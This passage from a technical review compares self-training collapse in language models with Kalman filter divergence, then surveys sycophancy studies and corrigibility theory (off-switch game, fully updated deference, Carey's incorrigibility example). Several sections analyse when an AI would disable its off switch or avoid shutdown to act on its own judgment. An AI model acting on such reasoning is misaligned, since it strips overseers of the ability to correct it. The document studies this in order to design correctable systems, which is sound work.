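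The number of problems also matters. In experiments by He and colleagues, the model trained for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. It stayed stable with 128 or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they used 32 problems on which almost every initial majority was wrong, accuracy on other maths tests still improved, so the outcome depends on more than whether the initial majority is right. They argue that training on a few problems changes the model's overall behaviour very little. Shafayat and colleagues add that the model's votes on a small set soon become unanimous, after which the rewards no longer change the model.

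It is less clear how a model's size and ability affect when it collapses. In He and colleagues' two comparisons within model families, the larger model collapsed sooner. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) finds that models with better initial maths scores tend to collapse later.

He et al. suggest using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with an answer key. The prediction worked well across seven models. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where the vote rewards agree with the true rewards less than 1% of the time, and measuring that agreement requires an answer key.

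### Entropy and exploration

Entropy loss is the closest counterpart here to an ensemble's vanishing spread. It also occurs when the rewards come from an answer key. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights on maths and programming problems with checked answers. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. They fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy H with

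R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy cannot rise above b − a, its value at zero entropy. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.6, for example, accuracy is 33% at an entropy of 1, 49% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. By the time entropy reaches 0.1, only one percentage point of improvement remains.

For Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

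They also derive how one update changes entropy:

change in entropy ≈ −η × covariance(ln p, A)

Here η is the learning rate, p is the probability of a token or answer, and A is its score relative to the average. Rewarding a likely answer lowers entropy, and rewarding an unlikely one raises it. In the nine-to-seven vote, the majority answer gets the reward, so entropy falls. An answer key would reward the other seven attempts, which would at first raise entropy by bringing the two answers' probabilities closer together. This fits He and colleagues' finding that entropy fell faster with votes than with an answer key.

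A model that has lost its variety cannot easily learn from a better reward. In the example, the right answer's share is 1.3% after ten rounds. Even if the developer then obtains an answer key, all sixteen attempts will usually be wrong, so they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. This is the extreme case of the p(1 − p) effect described earlier. Training on a supplied answer would avoid it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) likewise explains that a policy's entropy limits the size of its updates.

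Later work supports the link between entropy loss and overconfidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models that lose more entropy are also worse calibrated. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that entropy collapse is common with GRPO because updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it.

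The formula for accuracy has less support as a general law. Cui and colleagues note that experiments with other models and data showed different patterns. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites conflicting results, including improvements from deliberately lowering entropy, and questions whether entropy directly affects performance. The formula's fit to many runs does not show that raising entropy would raise accuracy.

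Entropy per token can also be the wrong measure of variety, because only variety in the final answers matters for a vote. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote almost random text, which has high entropy, but then gave the same final answer every time.

### Slowing the loss of entropy

GRPO limits how much a token's probability can change in one batch of updates, usually to 20% of its current value. A probability of 80% can rise to 96%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A remedy called Clip-higher raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster.

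Cui and colleagues propose two methods that target the few tokens whose updates lower entropy the most. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. Both methods resemble relaxation to prior spread, which also acts most strongly where an update removes the most spread. *Recipe*, a page in the documentation for the training library verl, lists the results for Qwen2.5-32B as percentages.

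| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.8 |
| Clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 52.2 |

Like inflation, these methods can overcorrect. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied GRPO's limits and found that maths performance fell both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy was productive. It advises developers to look at entropy together with validation accuracy.

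The results in the table come from training with checked answers. In training with votes, when the most common answer is wrong, these remedies could keep the right answer available for longer, but the reward would still favour the wrong one. Clip-higher helps a rare answer only if that answer is rewarded, and a vote rewards the most common answer.

A penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the original one, has done little to prevent collapse. He et al. found that a penalty of β = 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 steps. Zhang et al. used the same strength throughout, and their models still declined. The penalty was probably too weak. In the formula for the majority share, c = e^(1/β) is the total factor by which training can multiply the majority answer's odds when the reference model is fixed, and at β = 0.005 it is e^200. Keeping the wrong answer's share under 80% in the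 example would require a β of about 0.88, but a penalty that strong would hold back a right answer just as much.

Less evidence supports rewarding novelty. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a small entropy term to each token's score and describes the method as encouraging longer and deeper reasoning. Cui and colleagues, however, found simple entropy bonuses ineffective. An entropy bonus also rewards variety among wrong answers.

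### Separate and frozen voters

Shafayat and colleagues tried generating all the labels once, before training, from the original model's votes. This made training much more stable, and accuracy was similar to the peak with updated votes. The labels differ from question to question and stay fixed as the model changes, so giving the same answer to every question no longer earns a high reward. But the fixed labels are no more accurate than the original votes, so the model in the example would still learn the wrong label.

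Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result with self-certainty. When a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers, the trained model learned after about 100 steps to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable in that test when the scorer was updated along with the model. The two results are compatible because a frozen label is a single answer that the model has to match, whereas a frozen scorer grades any text, so the model can search for text that the scorer overrates.

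Houtekamer and Mitchell's two-ensemble filter also separates the source of an update from what it updates, by computing each ensemble's gain from the other ensemble. This works because the two ensembles have independent sampling errors, but a frozen copy of a language model favours the same wrong answers as the original. Sixteen new attempts from the copy would differ by chance, but the same wrong answer would still be the most common.

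Training a model on a different model's votes could work better than training it on its own. Suppose two models each have a wrong majority on 20% of questions, and their mistakes are independent. If each trains on the other's votes, 20% of the labels are still wrong, but the label and the model being trained are both wrong on only 4% of questions. Training therefore corrects most of the model's mistakes instead of rewarding them. Like the two-ensemble filter, this mainly reduces overconfidence and doesn't make the labels more accurate.

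If the developer keeps only the questions on which the two majorities agree, this discards roughly a third of the questions, and at most about 6% of the remaining labels are wrong. If the models always make the same mistakes, 20% of the labels are still wrong and the second model adds nothing. For models that learned from similar data, the error rate is probably between these two figures.

He and colleagues describe one method that combines votes from several models and another that adds votes on a reworded question, but they tested neither. Two models that keep training on each other's votes could drift towards the same answers. The two ensembles in a filter both receive real observations, which limit how far they can drift together.

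### A few checked answers

Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used their correct answers to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test they tried, so this small set was enough to keep the model close to its best on all of them. Like the innovation check, this check compares the model with outside evidence, and it detects a failure that the model's own reward does not reveal.

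Stopping early preserves the gains but does not correct mistakes the model has already reinforced. Correcting them would require using the checked answers in training. Shafayat and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both suggest combining real answers with the model's own rewards, but neither group tested this. Arazo and colleagues' image classifiers benefited from a guaranteed share of real labels in every batch, which makes the idea plausible for votes too. The real answers would have to include questions on which the majority vote is wrong, and where the model no longer produces the correct answer itself, it would need to learn directly from the supplied one.

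## Outside evidence and human correction

After a run of self-training, a model should respond to checked answers from developers and to corrections from users in conversation. A Kalman filter whose reported variance is too small responds too little to new observations. Language models are less consistent. They are less likely to change confident answers than unsure ones, but they often give outside claims more weight than the claims deserve. Machines that learn what people want are a closer parallel to the filter, because in theory they gain less from accepting correction as they become more certain.

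### Documents that contradict a model

Tests that put outside evidence in a model's prompt measure how far it changes an answer within one conversation, because the model's weights stay fixed. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one whose answer they had sometimes altered. Without a document, for example, GPT-4o gave 20 milligrams as the maximum daily dose of a drug, when the correct figure was 30. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45, but kept its answer of 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300.

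GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time when its own answer was right and the document was wrong. When only the document was right, GPT-4o kept its own answer 4% of the time. For Claude Opus, the most accurate model in the test, the rates were 31% and 4%. Both models were far more likely to adopt a document's wrong answer than to reject a correct one.

Models still followed the document less often when their original answer had a higher probability, with slopes between −0.1 and −0.45 depending on the subject. At the steepest slope, a rise in confidence from 60% to 95% would make a model follow the document about 16 percentage points less often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five models when they can draw on both the document and their own knowledge. Llama followed the document 85% of the time on facts it had learned weakly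 and 54% of the time on facts it had learned firmly.

Wu and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by keeping GPT-4o's original answer whenever its probability ranked higher than the new answer's. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model wrongly kept its own answer about four times as often.

Newer models still usually follow the document. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) finds this in every dataset it uses except one, although GPT and Claude models keep their own answers more often than the others. The most common failure is adopting a wrong answer without noting any conflict. Gemini and two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes that developers explicitly set how much the model trusts the document and have it present both answers. Setting that level of trust would resemble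 choosing an observation-error variance R for each instrument.

### How many observations a belief is worth

How often a model changes its answers does not show how firmly it holds each one. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both started with no idea of the coin's bias, both now give heads a probability of 50%. One more head raises the first person's estimate to 60% and the second's to 51%. Their predictions had the same entropy before that toss, so entropy could not have shown whose estimate would move more.

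Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measure this firmness directly and call it the weight of a belief. They show a model records with different shares of heads, add the same m new tosses to each, and fit two slopes. The slope a measures how much of the old difference between the records remains in the model's estimates, and S measures how much the new tosses move them. The weight is

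w = m × a / S

For 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, Bayes' rule gives a = 0.78 and S = 0.195, so w is 64, the number of old tosses. A model with a = 0.5 and S = 0.4 would have a w of 20. In a Kalman filter, w is R/P, and the gain for one new reading is 1/(w + 1). A filter close to divergence has a very large w.

Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters treated 64 tosses as equivalent to 20 to 53 tosses when they were given the full record, and to 9 to 151 when they were given only a summary of the counts. For Qwen3-32B, one way of asking the question gave weights of 24 for the full record and 128 for the summary. With 16 new tosses, these weights correspond to gains of about 40% and 11%, while the correct gain is about 20%. The largest model was no closer to the correct weight than the smallest.

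Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no count of the evidence and work out its weight each time from the text in the prompt. This would explain why three of the models did much better when they reasoned in writing first. Once they had written down the counts, they gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67. The proposal would also mean that a model has no stored P that could shrink within a conversation.

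A model's confident answer can also be easy for new evidence to overturn. The researchers changed some models' predictions by altering their internal signals. In two models with 8 billion weights, 16 new tosses erased most of the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. But in Qwen3.8-27B, the change lasted about as well as a belief based on real tosses.

The correct weight is harder to calculate on real subjects. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models up to 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis. The average shift would take Qwen3 from 50% to 73% for the true outcome, and Claude Opus 5 from 50% to only 58%. Opus 5 may respond too little to evidence, or it may already have known some of what the evidence contained.

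### A first answer and later advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with Bayes' rule on two-option questions. They asked a model for a city's latitude and recorded its confidence. They then gave it advice from an invented second model, choosing both the advice and the adviser's stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. In some trials they hid the model's first answer from it.

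Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 33% when it could not. When the advice it received disagreed with its first answer, those rates were 39% and 85%. Seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence, even though this gave it no new information. The model was not just copying that answer, because when researchers replaced it with a wrong one in a test on even and odd numbers, the model changed it 75% of the time.

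The same model overreacted to disagreement. With its first answer hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave its confidence at 37%.

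On a question with two options, Bayes' rule favours switching only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. The table compares this threshold with the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time, again with its first answer hidden.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Gemma's threshold | Threshold under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 50% |
| 60% | 92% | 60% |
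| 70% | 96% | 70% |

Advice with 50% accuracy contains no information, yet Gemma usually followed it unless the model's confidence was above 77%. The threshold depended on the accuracy of the advice, and above it the model quickly became resistant. If a self-training loop raised the model's confidence from 90% to 98%, it would go from usually accepting advice with 70% accuracy to usually rejecting it. Under Bayes' rule, the model should reject that advice at both confidence levels, so in this case its overconfidence would partly cancel its overreaction to advice.

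### Sycophancy and useful correction

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's views at the expense of the truth. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that factual sycophancy occurs mostly because models give the user's claim too much weight as evidence. In the paper's tests, models also followed false claims from other sources, and did so more often when the source seemed more reliable. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference.

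Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a user's suggestion 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 21% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 98% and 27%. A low rate is only partly an advantage, because half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Even when the source was credible, Opus 5 can have accepted at most 54% of these useful corrections.

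Opus 5 also treated the two sources similarly, with a gap of 6 percentage points compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Its low sycophancy therefore came largely from a low gain for both sources.

The remedies that Shapira and colleagues tested had a similar effect. Prompts that warned against deferring to the user also made models follow credible sources less. In two open models, the researchers removed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy. The models kept most of their general abilities but accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, even when the corrections were right. *BASIL* (2025) reports a more promising result, in which rewarding updates consistent with Bayes' rule during fine-tuning reduced both sycophancy and how far the models departed from the rule.

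### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action with value U to the person, but it has only a probability distribution over U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative.

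Without the person, the robot can get the larger of E[U] and 0, where E means the average over its distribution. By waiting, it gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

which is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The gain comes from the person's decision, which gives the robot information about U.

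Suppose the robot's distribution is a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. The gain is then

σ × φ(1/σ) − (1 − Φ(1/σ))

where φ and Φ are again the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If the robot assumes that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the stakes, the gain falls to

gain × (1 − 2e) − e

The last column of the table gives the value of e at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

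| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from waiting | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.42% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

At a standard deviation of 0.5, a robot that expects the person to be wrong once in a hundred decisions does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off when they modelled the person more realistically, as someone who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A robot that is completely certain defers only to a person who never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

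As the robot's uncertainty shrinks, its incentive to wait for a person's check falls much faster than a filter's gain. Halving the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 divides the variance P by four, which lowers the Kalman gain by at most a factor of four but lowers the benefit of waiting by a factor of more than 2,000. Like a filter, the robot uses the uncertainty it reports, even when that is wrong. If its standard deviation should be 1 but it reports 0.25, a person's check is worth 0.083, but the robot values it at almost zero.

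A robot is sometimes right to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. They also show that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

### Obedience under a wrong model

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers what a person cares about from their orders, some of which are bad. As the robot learned, it obeyed less, and eventually it followed only the orders that were best for the person. If the robot's model is right, this is an improvement, because a robot that always obeys can never do better than its orders. Its declining obedience then resembles the falling gain of a filter that estimates the temperature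 of a tank when that temperature really is constant.

The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of them obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to act well. A missing feature is like a direction in which an ensemble has no spread. Orders cannot correct the robot's estimate in that direction, and multiplying its uncertainty does not help.

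Milli and colleagues also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. A robot that has the right features and uses their estimation method should nearly always agree with the order. If the robot often disagrees, it keeps obeying from then on. The test is much like the innovation check. In the simulations, it improved the results when features were missing and barely worsened them when none were.

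A worse kind of error can make a robot ignore the off switch completely. Researchers call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", a 2015 definition quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which uncertainty about values does not make a robot corrigible.

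In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky values as 2 and 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain, but it takes the risky action because both values exceed 1. It also ignores a shutdown order for the same reason. In 5% of cases the robot loses 50, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than it can ever gain. Like a weather model's bias, the sign error does not appear in the reported uncertainty.

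### Fully updated deference

Even a robot without such errors may defer only for a while. Suppose the standard deviation of its estimate starts at 1 and it can observe people in other ways, each observation with a variance of 1. By the Kalman formula, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 after three observations and 0.25 after fifteen. If the mean stays at 1, the gain from waiting falls from 0.083 to 0.000002 over those fifteen observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that with other sources the robot might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

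Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection, and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, which favours making AI safer by keeping it uncertain about human preferences.

The article *updated deference*, published on LessWrong, argues that an AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept shutdown, because people know something it does not. But it could do better by learning what they know and then acting on it. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down so that it can act later.

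This would be harmless if the AI always ended up with the right values, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can specify a starting point that guarantees this. An AI that settles on the wrong values will resist correction as much as one that started with them.

### A floor on uncertainty

A designer could keep a robot's uncertainty above a minimum, as inflation does for a filter, but the usual amount of inflation would not be enough. With R = 1, an inflation factor of λ = 1.1 kept the water-tank filter responsive at a standard deviation of 0.30. In the off-switch game, a robot with the same standard deviation gains only 0.00004 by waiting. With λ = 2, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the gain is 0.025, so the robot tolerates an error rate of about 2.4%.

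With a floor that high, the robot keeps asking about actions that it has good evidence for, and it makes poorer choices of its own. The high floor also doesn't help a robot with a missing feature or one with Carey's sign error.

### Checking for a wrong model of the person

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let a robot arm conclude that none of its hypotheses about a person fits. They assumed that the probability of a movement x is proportional to

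exp(−β × C(x))

where C(x) is the cost of the movement under one hypothesis about what the person wants. A large β means that the person's movements fit the hypothesis closely. At β = 0 all movements are equally likely, so they reveal nothing about the person's wishes. The robot estimates β along with the preferences. If β is low for every hypothesis, its model is probably missing something.

Twelve people guided the arm while it carried a cup. The robot's hypotheses covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people steered the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the right hypothesis. When they steered it away from their own bodies, which none of its hypotheses covered, β was low throughout. The check failed when some people who were protecting themselves also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred that they cared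 about the laptop.

A robot that can detect that its model is wrong is not necessarily easier to correct. Bobu and colleagues suggest that such a robot could stop and ask, but that one doing a set task near a person could ignore corrections its model cannot explain. In their method for physical corrections, the robot makes each update in proportion to the probability that its model explains the correction. When people pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, a robot whose model included only distance from the table mostly ignored them. It avoided learning the wrong lesson, but it did not learn to keep the cup upright.

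Jazwinski and Bailie's rule for spacecraft raised the gain, the weight given to new measurements, after a measurement differed greatly from the prediction. A robot that ignores a human correction it can't explain does the opposite, because it treats the person as a noisy instrument. A designer who wants the robot to stay correctable has to add a rule that it defers to the person when none of its hypotheses explains a correction, as Milli and colleagues did.

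### A fixed commitment to accept correction

Carey considers another approach, in which a robot's code forces it to shut down when someone tells it to. Like a fixed gain, this rule does not depend on uncertainty. The person orders the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky one instead, orders a shutdown. This earns 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9.

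The rule fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which it applies. In another version of the example, the faulty robot takes a route where nobody can press the button, and the large losses return. A designer could give the robot the same reward for shutting down as for continuing, so it has no reason to prefer either. In Carey's version, the robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the button has a small drawback, but avoids the button if doing so brings even a tiny benefit. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this approach, known as indifference, along with agents that behave as if shutdown will never happen.

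Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. The module would have to work even if the reward function or the starting beliefs were wrong.

A fixed commitment also makes a system follow mistaken corrections. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual mode. Committing the system only to accept shutdown reduces this danger, because a mistaken shutdown usually does less harm than a mistaken instruction to act. A language model committed to accepting every correction would be sycophantic.

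### Whether added uncertainty is a false belief

A robot designed to be less certain than its evidence justifies has a false belief, which a capable learner may discover. Suppose the real variance of its estimate is 0.06, but the designer sets a floor that makes it report 1, and the observation error variance R is also 1. The squared innovation will average about 1.06, although the robot expects 2. A learner that adjusts its own uncertainty, as adaptive inflation does, would conclude that its reported variance is too large and remove the floor.

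Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve does not help either, because, as *updated deference* points out, an AI would just average over it. In the off-switch game, if the person's decision reveals nothing about U, a robot whose estimate of U has a mean of 1 expects 1 from acting and at most 1 from waiting. The robot therefore has a reason to defer only if the person's choices are informative, but then it can also learn from them until it no longer needs to defer.

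One reply is that the extra uncertainty may be justified. A robot's calculated variance assumes that its model is right, and its designers know that it probably isn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend representing this uncertainty accurately rather than adding as much as possible. Good predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Carey describes a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. It sees the person choose what looks like the same action every time, predicts this perfectly, and passes the test of its first orders, but then always takes the bad action. Removing its uncertainty because its predictions were accurate would have been a mistake.

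This reply works only if the robot also expects people to notice errors that it would miss even after considering all the evidence. *updated deference* treats how to design such a belief as an open problem, since a system that updates on evidence normally expects its updated view to be better. A fixed commitment avoids the objection because it requires no false belief, but a capable system may still have a reason to get around the commitment.

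### Tests on self-trained models

Very little of this work involves self-trained language models. The off-switch results and Carey's examples are calculations, Milli and colleagues ran simulations, and Bobu and colleagues used a robot arm. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) comes closer with a theory of agents that modify themselves. It argues that such an agent could discard concepts that do not improve its score, such as consent or deception, and that corrections about them would then look like noise to the agent. It does not claim to have confirmed this in deployed systems.

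The experiments on language models mostly used the models as their developers released them. Wu and colleagues, Kumaran and colleagues, and Shapira and colleagues did not compare a model before and after it trained on its own answers. Li and colleagues note that they did not test fine-tuned models. They suggest fine-tuning two models to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, then giving both the same contradicting evidence.

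A developer could add a similar test to every round of a self-training loop. The model would answer questions, receive contradicting advice of known accuracy, and answer again. If the advice moved the model's confidence less from one round to the next, and less than Bayes' rule requires given the model's measured accuracy, the loop would be making the model harder to correct. The developer would also need to count how many supplied answers fine-tuning needs to reverse a mistake, since a model corrected in one conversation can repeat the mistake in the next.
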